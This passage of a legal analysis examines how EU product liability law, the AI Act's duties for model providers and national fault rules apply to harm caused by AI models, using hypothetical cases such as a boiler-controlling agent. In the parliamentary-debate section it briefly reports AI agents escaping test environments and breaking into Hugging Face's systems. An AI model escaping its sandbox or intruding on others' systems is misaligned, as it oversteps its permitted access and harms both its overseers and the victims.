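The directive lets countries set stricter or milder rules only where it says so, which partly answers Voss's complaint about 27 different laws. Some differences will remain. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) found nine countries keeping the development risk defence, some with exceptions for particular sectors. Finland's draft leaves it out, so the defendant in case B could not escape liability to a Finnish family by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect. Reed Smith notes that compensation for pain and suffering may also continue to vary.

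The full impact that Złotowski wanted to see may take a long time to appear. The new rules apply only to newly marketed products, and Wolf Theiss expects in its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) that court decisions will take some time to clarify them. The Commission's first evaluation is not due until December 2030.

### The October 2026 debate

Parliament returned to the argument on 22 October 2026, during a Strasbourg debate officially about global rules for AI. Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. She argued that everybody would expect the manufacturer to pay, and nobody would call the charger innovative.

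Her comparison fits the Product Liability Directive fairly well, since an exploding charger and the boiler agent are both defective products that damage a home. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, could fairly reply that a law for such cases already existed. Van Sparrentak had a stronger case for a liability act that also covers testing and development, because an AI system, unlike a typical charger, could damage strangers' homes before its developer has sold anything.

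Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who had helped lead Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, spoke against new rules. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones, and said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had repeatedly said much the same at a summit in Dublin the week before. But Brando Benifei had pointed out shortly before the debate that the Act does not compensate anyone.

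The centre-right was divided. Soares reports that Voss, who belongs to it, proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory tests before release, incident reports and liability requirements. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, answered Kokalari by pointing to reports of agents escaping their test environments. Outside Parliament, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, after his company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. As a company, Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under the Product Liability Directive, and would have had to show under national law that OpenAI was at fault.

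## Does breaking the AI Act's rules for models count as fault?

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under national law, it would have to identify a duty that OpenAI had broken. So would anyone else whose loss falls outside the Product Liability Directive. The AI Act is the obvious source of such a duty, since it sets out in detail what a model provider must do. But lawmakers wrote those rules for a regulator to enforce, and in some countries a claimant cannot rely on a rule that was not meant to protect people like them.

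### The duties and their dates

Article 53 applies to every model provider, apart from some exceptions for open-source models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must:

- keep documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the authorities on request
- give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act
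- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and other key information does not have to prepare the documentation or the information for integrators. This exception does not cover systemic-risk models.

The Commission uses 10^23 calculations during training as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, images or video (European Commission's *General FAQ*). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations carries systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as carrying systemic risk, for example because of how many people they reach.

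Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the model (Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). They must record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

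These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026, but that should matter little to a court deciding on compensation, because a provider that skipped a required evaluation in spring 2026 still broke the law.

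The 2026 amendment left these dates unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. As a result, if the boiler in case B bursts in 2027, the US company will already have duties under the AI Act, but the heating company's duties as the provider of a high-risk system will not start until August 2028.

The heating company may never have those duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and a recital excludes systems meant solely to optimise performance or automate a task. The heating company built its agent to save fuel, so it has a good argument that the agent is not high-risk. The family could reply that software controlling the pressure in a boiler has a safety function whatever its seller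 calls it. The amendment weakened that reply, and the rules for models may now be the only part of the Act that helps the family.

### The protective-purpose rule

Under the protective-purpose rule, breaking a law supports a claim only if that law was meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. An English case from 1874, *Gorris v Scott*, is the usual illustration. A shipowner carried the claimant's sheep on deck without the pens the law required, and the sea washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the law was meant to stop animals from infecting each other, so the claimant lost.

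Courts that apply the rule usually also ask whom the law protects. A victim can rely on a breach of Article 55 if the article exists partly to keep dangerous models from hurting people, but has to base the claim on another duty if it exists only so that the Commission can supervise a market.

The proposed AI Liability Directive included a version of this test: its presumption of causation required a duty "directly intended" to protect against the damage. France told the Council of the European Union that this requirement would be very hard to apply. It feared that the parties would argue needlessly about a rule's theoretical purpose, and that victims would not know which faults counted. The concern was reasonable, because lawyers can make a respectable case for either reading of Article 55.

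### Why the duties may protect only the public

In July 2024, European Commission officials described the benefits of the AI Act's duties on model providers in a paper for national governments, document 12517/24. They said that documentation builds trust, testing catches risks before a model spreads into many products, and incident reports help maintain public safety. The officials concluded that the measures were "safeguarding societal interests rather than addressing individual harm", then asked whether the duties were directly intended to protect claimants, but did not answer. They also said the paper was not a Commission position, so a model provider could quote it in court but could not present its conclusion as settled.

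The wording of the Act further supports the provider's position. Article 55 is about risks "at Union level", and a risk is systemic only if it can spread widely through the companies and products that depend on a model. Providers report to the AI Office rather than to the public. Only the Commission can enforce these rules, and the Act gives integrators a specific right to complain to the Commission about a model provider but gives injured people no such right.

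Lawmakers have also been explicit when they wanted to protect individuals. Since 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendment has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Its recitals name women, children and "other individuals" among those it protects, and they preserve people's remedies under national law. A woman who appears in such an image could easily show that the rule was meant to protect her, but the rules for models contain nothing as clear.

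### Why they may protect individuals too

The claimant's best argument comes from the definition of systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, the definition covers foreseeable harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, as well as harm to society in general. According to the officials' summary of the recitals, systemic risks include major accidents and serious consequences for public health and safety. Fundamental rights belong to individuals, and major accidents typically injure individuals.

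The Act's definition of a serious incident also suggests that the reporting duty is meant to protect individuals. The definition includes the death of one person, serious harm to one person's health and serious harm to property. Lawmakers would have had little reason to set the threshold at a single victim if the duty were meant only to protect society at large.

A rule can protect both the public interest and victims, so calling it a "public interest" measure does not settle the matter either. The 2026 amendment describes the Act's rules for AI systems in general as protecting "public interests" in health, safety and fundamental rights, but the Commission's liability proposal treated five of the duties for high-risk systems as directly intended to protect victims.

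The Court of Justice accepted this in *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), a case about a diesel car with software that weakened its emission controls. It held that EU vehicle approval rules protected individual buyers as well as the public, and that member states must let those buyers claim compensation from the manufacturer. Germany's highest civil court had previously held that the rules did not protect a buyer's interest in avoiding an unwanted purchase.

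Three months earlier, the same court had decided the other way in a case about air pollution. A man living near Paris had claimed compensation from the French state for illness he blamed on dirty air. The court held that EU limits on air pollution had the general aim of protecting health and the environment, and did not give individuals a right to compensation from the state.

Neither case matches a claim against a model provider. The car's buyer had received a certificate in which the manufacturer declared that the car complied with EU law, and the court relied on that direct link. The family with the boiler has no such document from the US company. The pollution case concerned a government's duty to manage air quality across a region, which is very different from a company's duty to test its own product.

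Article 55 could sensibly be read as protecting people killed or injured when a systemic risk materialises, but not everyone hurt by an ordinary malfunction. The relatives in case C could then rely on it, but the family in case B probably could not. No court appears to have ruled on this yet. A national judge who is unsure can refer the question to the Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the AI Act would bind courts in every member state.

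### Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and France

The answer matters most in Germany, where section 823(2) of the civil code requires a person who breaks a law intended to protect someone else to compensate them. Courts ask whether lawmakers meant the law to protect individuals, if only as one aim among several, and whether private claims fit into its overall scheme. The defendant must also have been at least careless. Czechia raised a similar point about the AI Liability Directive, asking whether a claimant who had shown non-compliance with the AI Act would still have to prove fault.

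But a German claimant with a physical injury does not need section 823(2). Section 823(1) covers careless harm to life, health and property whether or not the defendant broke a statute. The family in case B could argue that a careful developer would have tested how its model behaves when it controls machinery, and cite Article 55 as evidence that such companies are expected to test. The protective-purpose rule is a bigger obstacle for a claimant company that has only lost money, because section 823(1) generally does not cover purely financial loss.

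Dutch law also has a protective-purpose rule, Article 6:163 of the civil code, which rules out compensation where the broken rule was not meant to protect against the damage the claimant suffered. But Dutch courts have softened it since a 1958 case in which dentists sued unqualified competitors. Breaking a law written to protect other people can help to show that the defendant also broke an unwritten duty of care towards the claimant. The Dutch government told the Council of the European Union that its courts had, in certain situations, developed fault-based liability into something comparable to strict liability. Arguing that Article 55 protects only the public may therefore not help a model provider much in Dutch courts.

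Belgium has no such general rule. According to its government, breaking a law is in principle a fault, no matter whom that law protects. Belgium's law on non-contractual liability, in force since January 2025, applies this principle to rules that require or forbid specific conduct. The duty to report a serious incident seems specific enough, but the duty to mitigate systemic risks leaves the provider so many choices that it could argue the duty does not require any specific conduct. If that argument succeeded, the claimant would have to rely on the general duty of care.

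Under Article 1240 of the French civil code, anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it. French courts generally treat the breach of a legal duty as a fault without also asking whom the duty is meant to protect.

In Case C, the same skipped evaluation could therefore lead to different lawsuits in France and Germany. A widow in Lyon could present the breach of Article 55 as the fault and concentrate on causation. A widow in Cologne would first have to argue about what EU lawmakers intended, or bring a negligence claim that used the breach only as evidence. Hacker's 2024 proposal to name Article 55 in the directive would have spared her part of the argument about intent.

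### Which duties help in cases B and C

The table shows how well a breach of each duty would support a fault claim, assuming the court lets the claimant rely on that breach.

| Duty | Case B: boiler agent | Case C: attack using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | Little use as a fault, but useful evidence | Little use as a fault, but useful evidence |
| Information for integrators (Article 53) | Good, if the provider left out a known weakness | None, as there is no integrator |
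| Copyright policy and training summary (Article 53) | None | None |
| Model evaluation (Article 55) | Possible, if the tests should have covered agents | Good |
| Mitigating systemic risks (Article 55) | Weak for a single accident | Good |
| Recording and reporting incidents (Article 55) | Good, if similar accidents had already happened | Good, if similar misuse had already happened |
| Cybersecurity (Article 55) | None, unless somebody tampered with the model | Only if the attacker stole the model or broke into the provider's systems |

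The duty to inform integrators could be the most useful one in case B. Suppose the US company found in testing that the model sometimes stops following numerical limits during long tasks, but left this out of its documentation. Unaware of the problem, the heating company connected the model to a boiler without an independent cut-off. According to the officials' paper, the documentation is meant to help integrators comply with the Act and use models properly. A strict German court might therefore decide that the duty protects the heating company rather than the family. But the family could instead rely on manufacturers' ordinary duty to warn about dangers they know of, and Article 53 would help show what the US company should have disclosed.

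The reporting duty only helps later victims. If the family's boiler is the first to burst, there was no earlier incident to report. If it is the fifth, and the US company learned of the other four but did not record them or look for a solution, the family has a much better claim. The company could answer that Article 55 requires it to report "possible corrective measures" rather than to carry them out. A judge would probably still find it careless to know about four burst boilers and do nothing.

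The duties to evaluate the model and mitigate risks fit case C well, because adversarial testing largely looks for ways an attacker could get round the safeguards. The recitals list misuse and the removal of guardrails among the factors that affect systemic risk. They also list a model's autonomy and its access to tools, and the family in case B would rely on this because an agent acting alone with access to a boiler injured them. The scale of the harm makes their argument harder, since one burst boiler is not a systemic risk, although a flaw that could burst thousands might be.

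The cybersecurity duty is of limited help to the relatives in case C, because the attacker had ordinary access to the model and got round its safeguards, and nobody broke into the US company's systems. If the attacker had stolen the model's weights and removed the safeguards, the relatives would rely mainly on that duty.

Incomplete technical documentation rarely causes an injury. A claimant could use the documentation to learn how the provider tested its model, but the provider gives it to the authorities, who must keep it confidential. The training summary is public, but it is the least useful of the Article 53 documents to someone who has been injured, because it mainly helps copyright owners find out whether a provider has used their work.

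None of this helps much if the model was still unreleased. According to the officials' paper, the duties apply once a provider has placed its model on the market. They do not apply to a model that the provider uses purely internally, unless the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. If agents running on an unreleased model break into another company's systems, the developer will argue that Article 55 did not yet apply. The victim could respond that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but that wording seems to assume a model that reaches the market, so ordinary negligence would be the safer basis for the claim.

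### The Code of Practice as a standard of care

Whichever duty a claimant relies on, the court will need to know what a careful provider would have done. The best available guide is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all model providers, and one on safety and security for providers of systemic-risk models.

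Providers may use the code to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 until there is a harmonised standard (a technical standard the EU has formally recognised). A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research notes that the code does not create this presumption, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested a standard for models. The code is therefore the most detailed benchmark a court can use, but it does not bind the court.

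A company that signed the code and then ignored part of it would struggle to argue that the precautions it had promised to take were unreasonable. A signatory that kept its promises would have good evidence of care, at least for the dangers the code covers. The safety chapter concentrates on four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Case C probably involves one of these.

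The boiler in case B does not fit so easily. The code's "loss of control" risk concerns models that people can no longer direct or shut down, whereas the heating company could presumably have switched its agent off. The US company might have followed the whole safety chapter without considering pressure limits. Its compliance would then be weak evidence that it had been careful with customers who run machinery. German courts already treat technical standards in roughly this way. Following a standard counts in a company's favour, but does not excuse it if it knew about a danger that the standard left out.

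Some providers have not signed the code, including Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not. These providers must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing is voluntary, so a court should not treat the refusal itself as carelessness. But a claimant can still ask why a provider did not run a test that its competitors had agreed to run. The provider should have an answer ready, since it needs one for the Commission.

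The code also contains commitments that a judge can understand without knowing much about AI. One is Commitment 8, which covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how to interpret it. Providers must allocate four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and independently checking that it is effective. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report includes a detailed checklist and compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

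In case C, the relatives' lawyer could ask the US company who was responsible for the risk of deliberate misuse and how much computing power that person had for testing. If nobody was responsible, the judge would not need an expert to see the problem. The company could fairly object that the report's recommendations are not law and go further than the code requires, but that would not explain why nobody was in charge of the risk.

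A Commission decision that a provider had broken Article 55 would be stronger evidence than any comparison with the code. In competition law, a Commission infringement decision binds national courts when victims later claim damages. The AI Act has no equivalent provision, though a court would need a good reason to disagree with the only authority that can enforce the rules for models. The Commission's enforcement powers are four months old, so claimants cannot count on such a decision soon.

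### Breach of a safety rule as proof of a defect

The protective-purpose rule also appears in the Product Liability Directive, where it helps the claimant prove a defect rather than fault. Under Article 10(2)(b), a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it does not comply with mandatory product safety requirements intended to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered (Council of the European Union, 2024). The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

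This test is slightly easier to meet than the one in the proposed AI Liability Directive because it omits the word "directly". It also applies in every member state, so a Belgian claimant relying on this presumption would have to discuss the purpose of Article 55, even though a negligence claim would not require it.

More basically, the duties for models may not be "product safety requirements" at all. Most of Article 55 governs what the company does, such as running tests and sending reports, rather than features of the product, such as a boiler's pressure valve. A model does not become less safe because a report arrives late. Claimants can point to a recital that applies the presumption to products without a legally required logging function, even though a log only records what happened. But a logging function is still a feature of the product. The duties to mitigate risks and protect the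 model from cyberattacks are the closest to requirements for product features, since a provider normally fulfils them partly by building safeguards into the model.

If a court rejected the presumption, it could still treat the breach as evidence of a defect. When courts decide whether a product is defective, Article 7 requires them to consider relevant safety requirements and any recall or other intervention by an authority. If the Commission had ordered the US company to restrict its model, the family in case B could use that order as evidence. Under the recitals, however, such an order does not by itself create a presumption.

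Article 7 could help the relatives in case C even more. Their product liability claim was weakest on whether the public can expect a model to withstand a criminal. But a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that EU law requires, whatever the public expects. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the use of their models, and the recitals list misuse among the factors that affect those risks. If the relatives can show that the US company left out a safeguard that this duty required, the company will find it much harder to compare its model to a kitchen knife, because no EU law requires knife makers to make their knives difficult to misuse.

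## Proving that a model caused harm further down the chain

Even if the relatives in case C prove that the US company left out a safeguard, they must show that the safeguard would have made a difference. Every claim against a model provider requires similar proof, whether the claimant alleges carelessness or a defect. This is usually harder to prove than in a claim against the integrator, because more happens between the provider's mistake and the injury.

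### The links in the chain

In case B, the chain might start with a breach, when the US company skips a test that would have revealed a weakness in its model. Because of that weakness, the model sometimes loses track of numerical limits during long tasks. The heating company's agent, which runs on the model, then sends the boiler a command that exceeds the pressure limit. An engineer at the heating company sees an alarm and decides to leave it until morning, and the boiler bursts. In a product liability claim, the chain starts with the weakness, which the family would call a defect.

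The family could lose its case against the US company if it failed to prove any one of these links. The table shows which links each law makes easier to prove.

| Link | National fault law | Proposed directive | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach or defect to the model's behaviour | Claimant usually proves it | Court may presume it | Court may presume it |
| From the model's behaviour to the product's output | Claimant usually proves it | Court may presume it | Court may presume it, with some doubt for components |
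| From the output to a human or company decision | Claimant usually proves it | Claimant proves it, if the directive applies at all | Court may presume it |
| From the output or decision to the damage | Claimant usually proves it | Claimant proves it | Court may presume it |

If the claimant met its conditions, the proposed directive's presumption of causation would have extended only as far as the AI system's output. A defendant could have rebutted it by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

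The Product Liability Directive allows a court to presume the whole causal link between a defect and the damage. Its application to components is less certain, because Article 8 makes the maker of a defective component liable if the component "caused that product to be defective", and the presumptions do not expressly mention this step. The family could reply that the model is software and therefore a product in its own right, so the court can presume that the model's defect caused the damage. That seems the more sensible reading, but the US company has a strong incentive to contest it.

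### Harm that passes through human judgment

Recital 15 of the proposed directive excluded damage that a person caused by acting on an AI system's information or advice. The European Commission reasoned that a claimant could trace such damage to a person, so causation would be no harder to prove than in a case without AI. Li and Schütte conclude in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* that the exclusion would probably have covered claims against doctors who misjudge the results of a diagnostic tool.

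The Commission's reasoning works for a claim against the doctor but not for one against the company that trained the model. The doctor's mistake comes after the tool has produced its result, so the patient does not need to know how the tool works. The company's mistake comes before the result, so the patient still has to find out why the tool missed the tumour, and the doctor's involvement only adds another link to the causal chain.

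Hacker's warning about rubber-stamping would apply if a bank paid a clerk to confirm 300 loan refusals a day, because each refusal would then count as a human decision. Belgium said in its comments on the European Commission's proposal that many important decisions already pass through human review. It wanted the directive to cover damage whether the AI caused it directly or a person caused it by following the AI's advice.

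The Product Liability Directive has no such exclusion, although a defendant can still argue that advice is information rather than a product. How much the customer can recover depends on who made the decision. If an electrician relies on the repair assistant in case A and injures the customer, the electrician's mistake does not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the customer. If the customer was careless, the court can reduce or refuse compensation.

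### Getting evidence from the defendant

Under Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive, claimants who have started a lawsuit can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. They must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends hearings. It can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, if the cost is reasonable. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

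Article 9 applies only to evidence that the defendant has. The European Parliament and Council left disclosure by third parties or before a lawsuit to national law. If the family in case B sues only the heating company, it cannot use Article 9 to obtain the US company's test results. It could sue both companies, but this may be expensive. Czechia told the other governments that a claimant there can sue several possible defendants together but generally pays the legal costs of those who turn out not to be liable. In Belgium, a claimant can bring another company into a case that has already started.

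The proposed directive would have allowed courts to order some companies that were not defendants to disclose evidence, but it had other weaknesses. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, point out that claimants would have had to identify a specific high-risk system and the right company before they knew what had gone wrong. They also warn that a defendant could have withheld evidence until the court presumed a breach, then produced it to rebut the presumption. The same tactic may work under the Product Liability Directive, which also allows rebuttal, unless national rules on late evidence prevent it. Noto La Diega and Bezerra note that in the United States, a party that withholds documents as privileged must describe them well enough for the other side to challenge the claim of privilege. A similar duty would help a family that does not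 know which tests a model provider ran.

Defendants can ask for evidence too. The retailer in case A could ask the customer for photographs of the light fitting or a saved copy of the conversation.

### The presumptions in Article 10

Under Article 10(3), once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Judges are to decide what is typical mainly by looking at similar cases. If the customer in case A establishes that the assistant tends to describe live wires as safe, an electric shock is typical damage. But if the court has presumed a defect only because the retailer refused to disclose evidence, nobody has identified a particular defect, so it is hard to say what damage would be typical.

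Article 10(4) is for more difficult cases. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions are met:

- Despite any disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the point, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity.
- The claimant shows that the point is likely.

The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology. A claimant must argue that the difficulties are excessive, but does not have to prove that they are or explain how the AI system works. The first condition should therefore be fairly easy to meet in many claims against model providers.

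The defendant can dispute either condition or rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that a valve failed before the agent sent any command. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe Article 10 as a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof in machine-learning cases. This slightly overstates its effect, because a full reversal would require the US company to disprove causation as soon as the family sued, whereas Article 10(4) requires the family to show first that causation is likely.

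### How likely is likely enough?

Suppose agents like the one in case B would have caused 6 accidents per 100,000 uses even if the US company had taken proper care, because of faulty sensors, worn valves and unavoidable errors. The company's breach raises this to 9. Six of the nine accidents would have happened anyway, so the chance that the breach caused any particular one is (9 − 6)/9, or 33%. If the breach raises the number to 15, the chance is (15 − 6)/15, or 60%.

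Courts in Ireland and Italy ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the damage. On these figures alone, a claimant there would win at 60% and lose at 33%. To pass this test, the breach has to more than double the number of accidents, here to more than 12.

German judges ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact before they accept it as proven. Germany's highest civil court explained in its 1970 Anastasia decision that this means enough certainty to silence doubts without excluding them completely. The test has no fixed percentage, but 60% is clearly too low. If a judge required a 90% probability that the breach caused an accident, the breach would have to raise the number of accidents tenfold, from 6 to 60.

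National law sets the ordinary standard of proof under the Product Liability Directive. The Directive does not define "likely" in Article 10(4), but the recital contrasts it with the "high degree of probability" that national courts often require. The table uses more than 50% as an assumed threshold. For a product liability claim, the 6 accidents are those that would have happened even without the defect in the model.

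| Accidents per 100,000 uses | Chance that the breach or defect caused a given accident | More-likely-than-not test | Germany's ordinary test | "Likely" under Article 10(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 33% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 15 | 60% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 60 | 90% | Passes | May pass | Passes |

In Germany, the same statistics could therefore be enough for a product liability claim but not for a negligence claim. This matters to claimants who can sue only for negligence, such as a company that has lost money.

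Article 10(4) may help claimants more than the table suggests, because a court can apply it to the defect and to the causal link separately. If there is a 60% chance that the model was defective and a 60% chance that such a defect would have caused this accident, the chance that both are true is 36%. The claimant could still win, because each point is likely on its own.

The calculation assumes that the breach adds accidents without preventing any others, and that nothing distinguishes this accident from the rest. Evidence about this accident can change the result. Suppose that 5 of the 6 unavoidable accidents involve false sensor readings and none of the 3 caused by the breach do. If the log shows that the sensor in the family's boiler was working, only 4 of the 9 accidents resemble theirs, and the breach caused 3 of those. The chance that the breach caused the family's accident rises from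 33% to 75%. If the log showed a false reading, the chance would be zero.

An all-or-nothing test also produces odd results. With 9 accidents, no family wins, although the breach harmed three of them. With 15, every family wins, including six whose boilers would have burst anyway. Dutch courts sometimes avoid this by awarding part of the damages. The Dutch Supreme Court did so in 2006 in the case of a smoker who developed lung cancer after working with asbestos.

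### When the integrator retrains the model

If an integrator has fine-tuned a model by training it further on its own data, the original provider will probably blame the fine-tuning for any harm.

Under the AI Act, an integrator that changes a model enough becomes a model provider, with duties limited to the change. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, the threshold is more than 3 × 10^24, far beyond what a heating company would use. Hacker and Holweg think such a threshold is not enough by itself, because fine-tuning on a small amount of data can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They would also treat an integrator as a provider if a structured review of the possible consequences revealed a major new risk.

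Some argue that any integrator that becomes a provider under the AI Act should count as the manufacturer of the modified model under the Product Liability Directive. Using one test for both laws would be simpler, but under the Commission's threshold almost no integrator would count as a manufacturer. The directive has its own test for cases where product safety law sets no threshold. Under that test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A court could find that even quite modest fine-tuning meets this test.

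The heating company is already the manufacturer of its agent, so this matters mainly if the US company argues that the modified model is no longer its product. It can hardly argue that if it authorised the fine-tuning. A company that modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. This defence makes sense for a car with new brakes but is difficult to apply to a neural network, because fine-tuning can alter numbers throughout the model.

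Hacker and Holweg propose running the same tests on the original model and the modified one to decide who caused the harm. If only the modified model produces the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, the integrator would be liable. If the original does so too, its provider would be liable, and if both companies contributed, they would be jointly liable.

Testing the original model is a good starting point, but its provider may still be responsible even if the tests find no fault. The model may have had safeguards that ordinary fine-tuning removes. If the provider knew this, sold fine-tuning as a service and did not warn its customers, its conduct was also a cause. Hacker and Holweg partly allow for this, since they would still hold a provider responsible for failing to warn integrators about known limitations.

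Statistical significance also depends on the number of tests. To distinguish 6 accidents per 100,000 uses from 9 with the reliability researchers usually want, an expert would need about 1.3 million runs of each version. Distinguishing 6 from 15 would take about 200,000. A model provider can automate these runs, but a family would have trouble paying for them. The family's expert would do better to test only situations like the one in which the boiler burst, where failures should be more common.

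### Instructions, tools and updates

Hacker and Holweg do not normally count it as a substantial modification when an integrator only connects the model to documents or writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. In their example, factory workers are injured because an assistant relies on outdated maintenance manuals. The company that built the assistant is responsible because it chose the manuals, and testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

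In case B, an expert could give the model the same sensor readings with and without the heating company's instruction to put savings first. If the model overrides the limit only when it receives that instruction, the heating company contributed to the accident. The US company may also have contributed if it knew its model tended to follow such instructions at the expense of safety. The expert would need the exact system prompt, because even redundant wording can noticeably worsen a model's output.

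If the heating company wrote the software that passes the agent's commands to the boiler, the US company is not responsible for that software merely because its model can connect to it. Under the directive's recitals, making a connection technically possible is not the same as consenting to it.

A provider that runs a model on its own servers may update it without telling anyone, so the version that the family's expert tests in June may not be the one that controlled the boiler in March. If the provider has deleted the March version, nobody can test it. The proposed directive would have allowed courts to order companies to preserve evidence about high-risk systems. Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive covers only disclosure, so the family would have to act quickly to seek a preservation order under national law.

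Comparing the earlier version with a later one that stays within pressure limits can help to show causation, if the provider still has both. But the later version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where providers could deposit the original versions of their models. If a provider had not deposited a model, courts could presume that the harm came from it, until the provider showed otherwise. They acknowledge that this would require new legislation. The repository would help little in disputes about updates unless providers deposited every version they released.

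### Random answers

A language model usually generates each word partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly one time and dangerously another. If a provider asks the customer's question once in court and gets a safe answer, that proves very little about the answer the customer received.

Repeated tests are more informative than a single test. Suppose an expert puts the exact question from case A to the model 1,000 times and gets 40 dangerous answers. A version without the defect gives 10 in the same number of tries. The chance that the defect caused the answer the customer received is (40 − 10)/40, or 75%, even though the model answers safely 96% of the time.

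Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell argues that unexpected outputs weaken causation and make the consequences harder to foresee. This is true of a failure that nobody can reproduce, but less so of one with a measurable rate, because a provider can foresee that some users will receive a dangerous answer without knowing which ones. German law also does not excuse a company merely because its software acts automatically. In 2013 Germany's highest civil court held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions its software had generated, once the company knew about them.

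### Deliberate misuse

The European Parliament and Council include some ordinary misuse in a product's reasonably foreseeable use, such as the mistakes of a distracted machine operator and the behaviour of children, so a manufacturer must expect it.

If a criminal uses a model in an attack, the provider will argue that the attacker's decision broke the chain of causation. Under the Product Liability Directive, this argument does not help the provider if a defect also caused the damage. In a negligence claim, whether the argument succeeds depends on national law. The claimant's best response is that the provider had a duty to prevent this kind of misuse, so the misuse can hardly excuse the provider. Hacker and Holweg cite German judgments under which manufacturers may have to guard against foreseeable misuse or warn about it.

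How the attacker got past the safeguards also matters. If the attacker used prompts, the model was still the one the provider had supplied. If the attacker downloaded an open model and altered its weights to remove the safeguards, Hacker and Holweg would normally call this a substantial modification. The provider could then argue that the attacker had used a different product. The claimant could answer that the provider had published a model whose safeguards were easy to remove.

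### When several companies are at fault

In case B, the model no longer accounts for the limit, and the heating company has not fitted an independent pressure cut-off. The boiler would not have burst if either the model provider or the heating company had avoided its mistake. Each mistake is therefore a cause of the whole accident, so each company can be liable for all of the damage, however they later share the compensation between them.

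The family's case is harder if the mistakes were alternative causes. Suppose again that 6 accidents per 100,000 uses are unavoidable. The US company's breach adds 3 and the heating company's careless fine-tuning adds 6, for a total of 15. The chance that the US company's breach caused a given accident is 3/15, or 20%, and the chance that the fine-tuning did is 6/15, or 40%. It is more likely than not (60%) that one of the two companies caused the accident, but the family cannot prove that it was more likely than not either company in particular.

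German law has a rule for cases where one of several people must have caused the damage but nobody can tell which. It would not help here, because there is a 40% chance that neither company caused the accident. Article 10(4) would not clearly help either, since neither company's defect is a likely cause on its own. The family might do better arguing that the finished agent was defective. The heating company is liable for defects in the agent whether they come from the model or from its own fine-tuning, and together these account for 60% of the accidents.

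### Which evidence helps, and who holds it

| Evidence | What it can show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of conversations or commands | What the product received and what it did | Integrator, sometimes the provider or the user |
| System prompt, connected documents and tool settings | Whether the integrator's choices caused the output | Integrator |
| Fine-tuning data and settings | Whether further training changed the behaviour | Integrator, and the provider if it sold the fine-tuning |
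| Version records and old versions of the model | Which model was running, and whether an expert can test it | Provider |
| Test results and incident reports | Whether the weakness was in the original model | Provider, and in part the AI Office |
| Damaged equipment and sensor readings | Whether something other than the AI caused the damage | Injured person, integrator or an insurer |

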